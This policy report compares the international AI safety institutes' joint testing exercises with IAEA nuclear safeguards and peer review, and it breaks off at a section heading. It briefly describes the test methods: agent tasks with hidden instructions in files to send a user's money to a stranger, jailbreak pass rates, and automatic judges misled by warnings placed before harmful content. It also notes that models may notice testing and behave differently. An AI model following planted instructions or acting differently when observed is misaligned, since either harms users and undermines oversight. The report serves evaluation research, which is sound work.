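Singapore ran both models in all ten languages on Moonshot, its testing software, and wrote the guide for judging the answers. The institutes that judged the answers each covered one to three languages. A third AI model also judged the answers, so that the institutes could see how far to trust an automatic scorer. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own. Australia drew on experts from five research groups, including a university institute, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

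On average, the human judges accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 points. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other. The models did worst against jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

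The automatic judge disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common reason was that a model opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what such a test needs and recommended consulting a professional. The automatic judge accepted the answer because it contained a warning, while the human judge rejected it because it seemed to encourage the test.

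Differences in national law caused another problem. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute, which judged the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was no longer malicious there. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether the same answer was acceptable, and sharing code would not resolve that disagreement.

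Vij and colleagues cover only the language tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain led a separate strand on cyber attacks, to which France contributed an internal benchmark.

### Testing agents without the United States

In July 2025 the Network published an exercise on AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as email or a web browser. Every member took part except the United States. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cyberattacks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists seventy contributors from the nine participating members.

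#### Fraud and leaked information

The fraud and leakage strand used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The testers had added Hindi to the list and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as submit an application with a fake identity. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were innocent but vague or risky, such as a request to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data was at risk.

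The agents passed far fewer of these tasks than the earlier chatbots had. A larger model with private weights (Model A) passed 46% on average across the languages, and a smaller one with public weights (Model B) passed 23%. Not every failure involved harm, because refusing an innocent task also counted as a failure, as did being unable to work the tools on the vague tasks. The total also included tasks that nobody could assess. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks.

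The sample was also small, with each model attempting the tasks only once per language. Assuming the tasks are independent, the standard error of a 46% pass rate is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156), or about 4 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is roughly 8 points either way. Model A's pass rates ranged from about 33% to 57% across languages. Chance could account for many of the smaller differences between languages, though probably not for the whole range.

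Translation added errors that statistical margins of error do not account for. The members had to translate the agent's tools as well as the tasks, and sometimes a tool failed because a name had been changed in the task but not in the tool. The two automatic judges did worse than the one in the previous exercise. One disagreed with humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%.

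#### Cyber attack

For the cyber strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models with public weights, Model E and Model F, on two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles. They allowed ten attempts at each puzzle and then changed one setting at a time.

The choice of hacking puzzles affected the scores more than anything else. With the standard instructions, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode, a set of 79 tasks, and 10.5% on Cybench, a set of 40 harder ones. Model F scored 56.5% and 8.2%. Someone told only that an institute had tested Model E on hacking puzzles could not predict whether its score was high or low.

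Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39%, while Model F's hardly changed. This may be because Model F's other settings restricted it to more likely words. The same temperature can therefore create different conditions for two models, so a report has to give the related settings too.

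Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of test environment faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. These faults may have made both models look weaker than they were, though a stronger model might have worked around many of them.

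Chance also affected the results. On 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a government that ran each puzzle once could have recorded either result for more than half the set. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so further attempts cost money but did little to reduce it.

The institutes also tried to find out how much computing to allow the models in each attempt. Neither model gained much beyond a million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). This may not hold for newer models, since UK AISI warned a year later that tests allowing little computing can understate what a model can do. Institutes that agree on a limit will have to keep revising it.

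### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Both of the 2025 exercises divided the work unequally. Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control, and an institute can have one without the other. Design authority covers what is tested and how it is scored. Infrastructure authority covers the computers, data, funds and model access that a test needs.

The dataset has one record for each member in each exercise, with ten each for the pilot and the language exercise and nine for the agent exercise, 29 in all. Each record shows whether the member led, contributed new parts such as tasks or metrics, or only translated and analysed. It also shows whether the member ran the main tests, ran tests of its own, or had no documented model runs. Three researchers coded the cases separately, then discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

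Britain and Singapore had a recorded role in all three exercises, and every other member had one in two. The table groups members with the same totals and gives the number of exercises in which each of them led, contributed to the design or ran models, according to Adan and colleagues:

| Members | Led | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
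| Japan, United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any exercise. Canada is rich, so national income alone cannot explain the pattern. The EU's AI Office was in the opposite position to Kenya. It ran cyber tests that others had designed and has no recorded design role.

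The finding about leaders depends partly on who counts as a leader. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a third leader of the agent exercise, while Seah and colleagues list only Singapore and Britain. Adan and colleagues also list only those two, and record no model runs by Japan in that exercise. If the Australian account is right, Japan was a leader with no recorded model runs, which makes it an exception to the finding.

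The study is limited by its reliance on published documents. The pilot report names only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 records are blank. Adan and colleagues stress that "not documented" means unreported, not absent, and that reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. They also can't tell whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models and couldn't, or agreed to specialise in other work. They plan to interview participants to find out.

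### Kenya's part in the agent exercise

Kenya had its largest role in the agent exercise. Its staff wrote ten new fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools the agents would need. Apart from the exercise's leaders, only Kenya and France contributed new tasks. Kenya also translated the test material into Kiswahili, judged the results in that language and helped analyse the cyber tests. Four of the report's co-authors are Kenyan.

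Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on Moonshot and supplied the guide for judging them. Kenya therefore decided what some of the tasks contained, which Adan and colleagues call "content authority", but not how the exercise defined or scored a failure, which they call "framework authority". They classify Kenya's role as "extractive collaboration", their term for projects in which African participants supply labour, data or limited design work while others control the resources.

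That label seems too harsh for this case. The same category includes a Barcelona study in which African hospitals supplied ultrasound scans and had no documented part in the design or analysis. Kenya added risks it had chosen to an international test, and its staff analysed the results under their own names. Kenya did depend on Singapore, though. If Kenyan reviewers suspected that a badly translated tool had caused a low Kiswahili score, as happened in several languages, they could correct the tool. But the published reports do not show that they could rerun the test to see whether the score changed.

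Singapore ran every test under the same conditions, which made it easier to compare languages. In the pilot, three teams running the same test got different scores for reasons unrelated to the model. If each member had tested its own language on its own system, nobody could have separated differences between languages from differences between set-ups. But with a single set-up, any mistake would have affected every language, and most members had no results of their own that might have exposed it.

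Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to models and computing, and that each lead at least one family of tasks. A cheaper first step could be to follow the language exercise, in which Singapore ran the complete test and Japan and Australia then repeated the parts in Japanese and Mandarin. If Kenya did the same for Kiswahili, the main results would stay comparable and Kenya could check those that concerned it. The Moonshot software and the prompts from the exercise are already publicly available for free. Kenya would still need computing, staff time and, for a model with private weights, access from the developer.

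It is harder to show that unequal roles made the results worse. In the agent exercise, automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the scoring tools worked worst for the participants with the least control over them, but do not claim that the lack of control was the cause. In the language exercise, the judge disagreed with humans most often in Japanese, although Japan was one of the countries leading the exercise. Kiswahili was not among the six languages with a disagreement rate above 5%. The difficulty of each language and the quality of its translations may matter more than who ran the test.

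Unequal roles are still an obstacle to pooling results. A country that never runs the tests cannot check other countries' findings before accepting or rejecting them. It may accept them because it has no choice, in which case neither government learns whether the findings deserve trust. A poorer country may also stop contributing languages and local knowledge if it expects others to keep the equipment and make the decisions.

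### The best-practice document of July 2026

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document. It is meant to help outside testers and make their results easier to compare, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document covers automated tests, in which software or another AI model scores the answers.

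*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, makes recommendations for testers, many of which address problems from the three exercises. It advises testers to define what they want to measure before they start and to record the exact model version, settings and code. It also recommends running each question several times, reporting uncertainty, keeping complete logs, and comparing an automatic judge's decisions with human ones on a representative sample.

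In response to the problem they had met with SQuAD2.0, the members also advised that testers should always score answers in the same way, but may need to adapt the instructions to each model if they want to know what it can do at its best. Two institutes that follow this advice could still get scores as far apart as the British and American ones in the pilot, but each would have recorded its choices, so a reader could see where the gap might have come from.

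Testers should not adjust their instructions using the questions that count towards the final score, since they might only find wording that suits those questions. The document's rule of thumb is to use 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and 20% to 30% for the final test, plus a handful for early experiments. On a test of 40 questions, that would leave 8 to 12 for the final score, and a single answer could move the result by 8 to 12 points. The members acknowledge that the number of questions matters more than the percentages. The split would do the most harm to small specialised tests, which are expensive to write.

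The document leaves out much of what governments want to know about dangerous models. It does not cover agents, attempts to get past safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, or how much a model helps a person carry out a task. It also does not explain how testers should build new tests. The members named agents as the main subject of their next guidance.

It also leaves out how to interpret results, although the members promised in 2024 to work on shared approaches to interpretation. Two institutes could follow every recommendation, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model was dangerous. A government relying on a foreign test would have to make that judgement itself or accept the other country's.

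The members say they have not answered other questions, such as whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice and what testers with little money should do first. They also have no settled way to measure whether a model has noticed it is being tested when it doesn't say so. An agent in the 2025 fraud tests did say so when it created a fake identity as instructed and advised using "such simulations" responsibly.

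Secrecy will limit how far the members can follow their own advice about records. In a post for the Network, Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about aims and methods but withholding sensitive details of cyber, biological and similar tests. For a sensitive test, the members would need a private way to exchange code and logs as they did in the pilot.

### What the members managed to pool

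The Network has made the most progress in pooling methods. Its members used each other's software, translated shared test questions and learned which settings they need to report. This pooling continued even without American participation, since the cyber strand of the agent exercise used a version of Cybench that CAISI had built and made public.

The joint tests pooled people in a looser sense. Specialists from several countries worked on the same test and together covered languages that few institutes could have handled alone, so members did not have to hire speakers of every language. But the published accounts describe staff who worked for their own institutes, at the expense of their own governments or research groups. The accounts mention no international team and no loan of a tester from one institute to another. The exercises also took a good deal of time, with weekly meetings in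 the pilot and seventy contributors to the agent exercise.

The institutes made the least progress on pooling results. They published their findings jointly, but presented them as lessons about method, and the models they tested were already available. In the language exercise, they named the two models without revealing which score belonged to which, and in the agent exercise they identified the models only by letter. Another government could not have used those scores to decide whether a particular model was safe to release.

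These choices made cooperation easier. They also let a member stay out without apparent consequences, as the United States did in July 2025 before hosting the directors' next meeting that December. Refusing to join a test of an unreleased model would matter much more, because the member that refused might be the only one with access to the model.

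## How the IAEA staffs and runs nuclear safeguards

AI institutes can choose whether to join a shared test, but most states inspected by the IAEA, the UN-linked nuclear agency, have a legal duty to let its inspectors in. The agency employs these inspectors itself. They check that states don't divert declared peaceful nuclear material to weapons or hide material they should have declared. These checks are called safeguards. The agency also reviews the safety of nuclear plants with experts borrowed from member states, but under different rules.

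### From a uranium bank to an inspectorate

The IAEA began as a plan for sharing uranium. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international body, which would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. Governments then negotiated the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, which took effect in July 1957.

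The uranium bank never became important, because countries could buy fuel directly from one another, but the agency's other functions lasted longer. One article of its Statute lets the IAEA apply safeguards to anything it supplies, and to other nuclear activities when the states concerned ask. The same article also tasks it with encouraging "the exchange and training of scientists and experts".

In the early years a state might accept safeguards on one reactor because the seller insisted, and then build another that nobody inspected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) closed most of this gap when it came into force in 1970, more than sixteen years after Eisenhower's speech. Every member must accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, except the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The IAEA's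 *The Structure and Content of Agreements* contains the standard terms and serves as the model for each state's own agreement.

### Where the inspectors come from

The IAEA advertises inspector posts and hires individuals itself, rather than having governments appoint them. Many inspectors learned their trade in a national nuclear programme, at a reactor, fuel plant, laboratory or regulator. The IAEA's Statute requires it to put competence first, recruit from a wide range of countries and keep its permanent staff to a minimum. Its employees may not take instructions from any government, including their own.

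Professional staff usually start on a three-year contract, and the agency normally limits their service to seven years. This rotation brings in people with recent experience and returns trained staff to their own countries, but the agency loses inspectors who have spent years getting to know a complicated plant.

New inspectors take a six-month introductory course. Eleven completed it in the year to June 2025 and another eleven started in March 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). If the agency had 275 inspectors and replaced all of them every seven years, it would need about 39 recruits a year, so these numbers suggest that it applies the seven-year limit loosely to inspectors.

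The agency has no nuclear power plant of its own, so it also depends on its members for places to train staff. It ran 78 staff courses that year, 34 of them outside its Vienna headquarters, mostly at members' nuclear facilities. It also trains young professionals from countries with few nuclear specialists. Since 1983, 191 people from 75 states have gone through this traineeship, which now lasts nine months and prepares them for careers in their own countries.

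#### Experts on loan

The agency borrows "cost-free experts" for skills it cannot easily hire. A member state sends a specialist to Vienna, usually for a particular project, and keeps paying the salary. This gives the lending state some influence over what the agency works on, since it can choose which projects to support.

States also contribute through national support programmes, which supply research, equipment, reference materials and access to plants. In the year to June 2025, 23 states and the European Commission worked on 281 tasks for the agency. For example, Germany supplied software for a handheld radiation detector, and the United States supplied a system that measures uranium in cylinders without an inspector present.

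Specialists from thirteen states, including the rivals Russia and the United States, helped the IAEA define a model of a secret nuclear plant, with standard estimates of how long it would take to process enough material for a bomb. The agency uses the model to judge how quickly a real state could do the same. Russia and the United States could contribute to this shared method without having to show each other a particular plant.

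### How many people, and how much money

The IAEA had 848 safeguards staff from 95 countries in 2023. They worked with a regular budget of €162 million, which all member states fund through compulsory dues, and €28 million in additional contributions.

Published counts of IAEA inspectors differ. An older IAEA brochure gave a core group of "over 275", while heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* put the number at 350. The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) gave about 800, but that is close to the size of the whole safeguards department and probably includes analysts, technicians and laboratory staff. The agency therefore seems to need about two other people for each inspector.

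In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 checks in the field at more than 1,400 sites in 190 states, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. The number changes little from year to year. In 2022 the agency made 2,975 checks, which took 14,066 days in the field, or just under five days each. Safeguards funding that year totalled €178 million, or about €60,000 per check, including the laboratories, satellite images and office work behind it.

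Member dues keep the agency from depending on the state it is inspecting, but it still depends on its largest contributors. The United States and China are together due to pay 45% of its budget, and The Korea Times reported in September 2026 that both were increasingly failing to pay on time. In June, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had warned that it could not meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. A member more than two years behind on its dues can lose its vote, but that penalty gives the agency little leverage over a country whose money it needs.

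### One inspection, from declaration to conclusion

A fuel fabrication plant turns low-enriched uranium into reactor fuel. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors. Enrichment raises that share to around 3–5% for an ordinary power reactor and about 90% for a weapon.

**The state declares what it has.** The operator records every batch of uranium that enters, leaves or stays in the plant. The national nuclear authority sends these accounts and the plant's design to the IAEA. Inspectors check the design on site to learn where material could be removed unseen. By June 2025, 127 states were using a secure online portal to submit such documents.

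The IAEA proposes inspectors to a state by giving their names, nationalities and qualifications. Under the model agreement, the state can object to any inspector, either when proposed or later, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. The director general refers the matter to the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, only if repeated refusals impede inspections.

The right to object to individual inspectors makes it easier for a state to accept foreign inspectors, but the state can also use it to remove the best ones. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors with specialist knowledge of enrichment. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said they made up about a third of the agency's most experienced group for Iran. The agency protested, though the safeguards agreement allowed Iran to object to each of them.

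IAEA inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's report, count the containers, and choose some at random to weigh and scan. Each isotope gives off gamma rays of particular energies, so inspectors can estimate how enriched uranium is by holding a detector against its closed container. For a more precise measurement, they send a small sample to a laboratory.

**Inspectors seal what they have checked.** A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, though it cannot stop them. If the seal is intact, the next team does not have to measure the contents again. The agency checked 25,600 seals in 2022. Inspectors used to send the older metal seals to Vienna for examination, but they can check a newer type on the spot. Cameras cover the places that seals cannot, and some send their data directly to the agency. At seven Canadian facilities, image-recognition software now helps inspectors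 review the pictures.

**Inspectors look for traces of undeclared work.** They wipe small cotton cloths over walls and equipment. Uranium processing spreads microscopic particles that are very hard to clean away, and a laboratory can measure the enrichment of a single particle. If a plant has declared no uranium enriched above 5% and a cloth picks up particles enriched to 60%, the state has to explain where they came from.

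**Several laboratories analyse the samples.** The agency has its own laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, which is part of a network with 26 other approved laboratories. The network covers thirteen countries, including China, Russia and the United States, and the European Commission. The agency codes samples to hide their country of origin from the laboratories, and it can send parts of the same environmental sample to more than one laboratory. A government that wanted to incriminate a rival or protect an ally would have to falsify a result without knowing which country the sample came from, and other laboratories might contradict it. The agency also runs regular exercises that compare the laboratories' results to identify laboratories that measure badly.

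**The agency reaches a conclusion about the state.** A group of staff compares the inspection results with the state's declarations, satellite images, trade data and public sources. Senior managers and committees review the work, and each year separate teams re-examine the evaluations of selected states. The Board receives a detailed annual report and releases a summary to the public.

The wording of a conclusion depends on how much the agency could check. For 75 states, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 2025. For another 63 with the same legal agreements, it concluded this only about the material they had declared, because it had not finished checking for undeclared material.

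### How a "significant quantity" sets the workload

Inspectors cannot check everything, so the agency needs to decide how large a loss of nuclear material they should be able to detect. Its unit is the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235).

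The second figure counts only the uranium-235, so at 60% enrichment a significant quantity is about 42 kg of uranium (25 / 0.6). Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). That contains at most 264.5 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6), or 10.6 significant quantities. This fits Grossi's warning that the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

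The unit determines how many containers inspectors need to check. If a store holds *N* identical containers and a thief would have to empty *d* of them to obtain a significant quantity, the approximate number to check at random is

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*d*))

where *β* is the chance of missing the theft that the agency is prepared to accept. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief would have to empty four to get 8 kg. For a 90% chance of finding at least one of them, inspectors must check 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or about 44. If each container held only half a kilogram, the thief would have to empty sixteen, and inspectors would need to check about 14. The agency can thus leave most of a store unmeasured and still state its chance of detecting a theft.

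Plants that handle powder, liquid or gas are harder, because there are no fixed items to count. Here inspectors calculate the "material unaccounted for":

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer should be zero, but every measurement has some error. If a plant processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, a 1% measurement error would leave an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Calculating the balance every month reduces the uncertainty to about 7 kg per balance, but a thief who took a little each month could still build up a stock. The agency therefore adds cameras and unattended instruments at such plants, and at Rokkasho it helps run an on-site laboratory.

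How often the IAEA inspects nuclear material depends on how quickly the material could be made into a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as it reminded Iran in July 2025. The usual goal is three months for plutonium still inside used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

The agency also considers the state as a whole. Its analysts list the routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb and estimate whether each would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. The agency gives more attention to short routes and the most sensitive materials. By June 2025 it had used the latest version of this method to write or update plans for 45 states. In almost all of them, the expected number of field checks stayed the same or fell.

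The figures are based on convention as well as physics. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than a significant quantity, and some specialists have long argued that the agency should lower its thresholds. Inspectors would then have to check more containers, and member states would have to pay for the extra work. Even an imperfect threshold helps the agency plan its work and apply the same rule across states.

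### Keeping a plant's secrets

A fuel or enrichment company could lose a great deal if inspectors passed its designs to a competitor. Under the model agreement, the IAEA must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Its older safeguards rules, which still apply to some countries, forbid staff to disclose such secrets to anyone, even within the agency, except the director general and colleagues he authorises.

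In 1997 the Board approved stricter rules for confidential information. The agency classifies it, shows it only to staff who need it for their work, and keeps the more sensitive material on computers that aren't connected to the internet. The safeguards department runs these systems itself.

Inspectors can also do much of their work without seeing secret technology. Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, whose design is valuable to companies and to anyone trying to build a nuclear weapon. In the early 1980s, the countries with centrifuge technology agreed with the IAEA on short-notice visits to the centrifuge halls. Inspectors could check that nobody had rearranged the pipes to make highly enriched uranium, without studying how a centrifuge worked. Separately, they measured the uranium entering and leaving the plant.

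The agency's findings about states seem less secure than its records on plant designs. It sends confidential reports on Iran to member governments, but the Associated Press saw the June 2026 report before publication, and AFP did the same with a report in November. Companies have less reason than governments to worry about these leaks, because the reports cover quantities of material and refusals of access, not centrifuge design.

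### Iraq and the limits of inspecting only what a state declares

Before 1991, Iraq ran a large secret enrichment programme while appearing to meet its obligations under the NPT. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where they checked the declared reactor fuel and found none missing. Some of the enrichment work took place in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which inspectors had not visited because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to accept inspections almost anywhere, and the agency's teams found the programme within months.

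Iraq obstructed the inspectors. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment. In September, Iraq held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days after the inspectors found documents on the weapons programme. The Security Council insisted that Iraq release the team and let it keep the documents.

Besides wider legal powers, the new teams had weapons specialists from national programmes and intelligence from governments, and Iraq feared further attack. But the specialists could not have found much if Iraq had been free to keep them out of undeclared buildings.

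The same inspections also exposed a danger in borrowing staff. While the IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons, a separate UN commission looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Governments lent and paid many of its experts. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work as cover for eavesdropping on Iraq. The UN replaced the commission with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. Even if an expert on loan is honest, a suspicious state has reason to distrust one paid by another government.

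The agency responded to Iraq partly with improvements that needed no new legal authority, such as taking swipe samples at places inspectors could already visit. Other changes did need new authority, so in 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, a further agreement that each state could choose to sign. A state that signs must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research, and imports and exports of equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on a nuclear site. The state may cover sensitive equipment or restrict the inspectors' route, but it must then try to answer their question another way.

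By the end of 2025, 138 states with a full safeguards agreement also had a protocol in force. Another 32 had only the full agreement. For those states, the agency could draw conclusions about declared material but not about what they might be hiding. Experience does not help inspectors find hidden material in buildings they are not allowed to enter.

### Iran and inspectors who cannot get in

Iran has had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 1974, and the agency has an office dedicated to Iran. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol for some years without bringing it into force, but stopped in February 2021. Inspectors were in the country in June 2025 when Israel, later joined by the United States, began bombing its nuclear sites. The IAEA told its Board in June 2026 that it had decided by the end of June 2025 to withdraw all the inspectors for their safety.

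The IAEA resumed inspections at Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant at the end of August 2025, but could not return to the bombed sites at Natanz, Fordo and Isfahan. It stopped all field work in Iran in February 2026, the month a second war began, though it visited Bushehr again in June and September. Bushehr was the site that worried other governments least, because its reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to about 4.5%.

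In June the United States and Iran signed an interim accord. Iran's deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to admit inspectors, but two days later IAEA chief Grossi said the accord required it. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported that inspectors would start by checking whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any material was missing. The inspectors knew how to proceed, but Iran did not let them carry out these checks.

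In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In November the agency told member states that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency should have been checking the highly enriched uranium every month but had not seen it for more than sixteen months.

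Iran maintains that it has kept its obligations under the IAEA's rules, and the agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that on 15 November the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would not be allowed into the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was definitively over. He suggested that the request for access was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Whatever his motive, a report on the damage at Fordo would interest the air forces that bombed it as well as the agency.

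Expertise is still of some use at a distance. Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged sites since June 2025. But satellite images cannot show what is inside a container or how much uranium is in a tunnel. The Board can report a state's refusal to admit inspectors, but it cannot force the state to let them in. Enforcement depends on the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

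### How far AI testing resembles safeguards

Most published criticism of the nuclear analogy is about proposals for a new AI agency. Nuclear inspection also differs from AI testing in several ways, some of which make AI testing easier.

#### Counting uranium and copying software

Taking 8 kg of plutonium from a store leaves 8 kg less in it, but copying an AI model leaves the original unchanged, so no calculation like "material unaccounted for" can reveal the copy. A seal on the developer's computers would not reveal a copy made before the seal was applied. The copy is also easy to carry. Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the international network's first joint test, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a pocket-sized drive.

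Inspectors could count the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, since chips are physical objects and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity. The count would let inspectors estimate how much computing power a company had, but they couldn't learn from it whether the company's model could help someone make a weapon.

Once a developer has agreed to a test, an AI model is easier to share among testers than a nuclear sample because it can be copied. A nuclear laboratory uses up some of its sample, and the IAEA has to carry the rest across borders. Ten AI institutes could test identical copies of a model on the same day, or connect to the same copy remotely.

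#### Slow and fast technology

Nuclear inspectors can rely on knowledge that lasts. The physics of uranium does not change, and Iran's safeguards agreement is more than fifty years old. The IAEA also often knows about new plants years ahead. It is preparing for a Japanese fuel factory whose main building should be complete in 2028, and for an underground store in Finland.

AI testers have much less time than nuclear inspectors. A model solved UK AISI's Zero Energy test within hours, and some tests could be obsolete by the time an AI inspector finished a six-month introductory course. The case for rotating staff is therefore stronger in AI than in nuclear inspection, because people who have recently worked at a leading company know things that a long-serving official may not. However, they also bring conflicts of interest, which have already caused problems for CAISI and UK AISI.

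Law adapts even more slowly than training. Six years passed between the discoveries in Iraq and the model Additional Protocol, and dozens of states still do not have one in force. An AI agreement that listed particular models or tests would be out of date before most states had ratified it. An agreement would have to describe testers' rights in more general terms, such as access to models before release and without their safeguards.

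#### States, companies and legal duties

Private companies run nuclear plants in many countries, and IAEA inspectors visit those too, so private ownership of AI models would not by itself rule out similar inspections. Nuclear operators have to let inspectors in because their governments have signed agreements and can enforce them through national law. Neither the British nor the American government has placed such a duty on AI developers.

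Nuclear companies also have a commercial reason to cooperate, because most exporting countries will not sell reactors or fuel to a state that refuses safeguards. Sama Bilbao y León, who heads the World Nuclear Association, said in World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint* that safeguards give confidence to investors as well as governments. An AI company that turns away testers, by contrast, can still sell its model almost everywhere.

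The treaty's division of duties would fit AI badly. Full safeguards apply to states that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers let the agency into selected facilities under voluntary offers. Two of those five, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI developers. An AI treaty with the same terms would give inspectors the strongest rights in countries with the least advanced models. The voluntary offers may be a more useful precedent, because they show that a powerful state will sometimes accept foreign inspectors when it doesn't have to.

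#### Measurements and tests

A container of uranium has one true enrichment level, and two competent laboratories should be able to measure it within a known margin. AI institutes have no reference model with a known correct score. Their 2024 pilot showed that set-up mistakes can produce different scores for the same model on the same questions. Exercises like those the nuclear laboratories run regularly would catch many of these mistakes, and the AI institutes could run them on public models at little cost.

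Even with an agreed score, AI testers would still have to judge how dangerous a model is, whereas nuclear inspectors only have to verify that plutonium is where the state said it was. States could choose a threshold score by convention, as they did with 8 kg of plutonium, but they would have to revise it as they learned which scores corresponded to real harm. An AI model may also detect a test and behave differently, while inspection does not change how uranium behaves.

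#### Money and people

International AI testing on this scale would not be especially expensive. UK AISI's £66 million a year is about €76 million (at €1.15 to the pound), or 40% of what the IAEA spent on safeguards worldwide in 2023. Hiring the experts would be harder than funding the work. The IAEA recruits from national nuclear programmes that have trained specialists for decades, and from an industry that does not usually offer them multimillion-dollar pay packages.

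An AI body could start with a network like the IAEA's laboratories, which needs few permanent staff. It might approve existing national institutes and ask several of them to assess the same model independently. It would be hard to hide who made the model, because a chatbot's answers often reveal this. But the body could remove the names from records of completed tests and send the records to institutes in several countries for scoring. The developer would then have to trust only one institute with the model, and governments could see whether their experts drew the same conclusions from the same evidence.

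## How nuclear safety reviews borrow experts from member states

The IAEA employs its own safeguards inspectors, but it borrows most of the people who review the safety of nuclear plants. Governments insist on safeguards because they fear that another state might secretly build a bomb, but they have left preventing accidents to the state where the plant is located, whose regulator licenses and inspects it. The IAEA publishes safety standards and, when a state invites it, sends a team from other countries on a peer review mission to compare the state's practice with those standards.

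### An operational safety review, step by step

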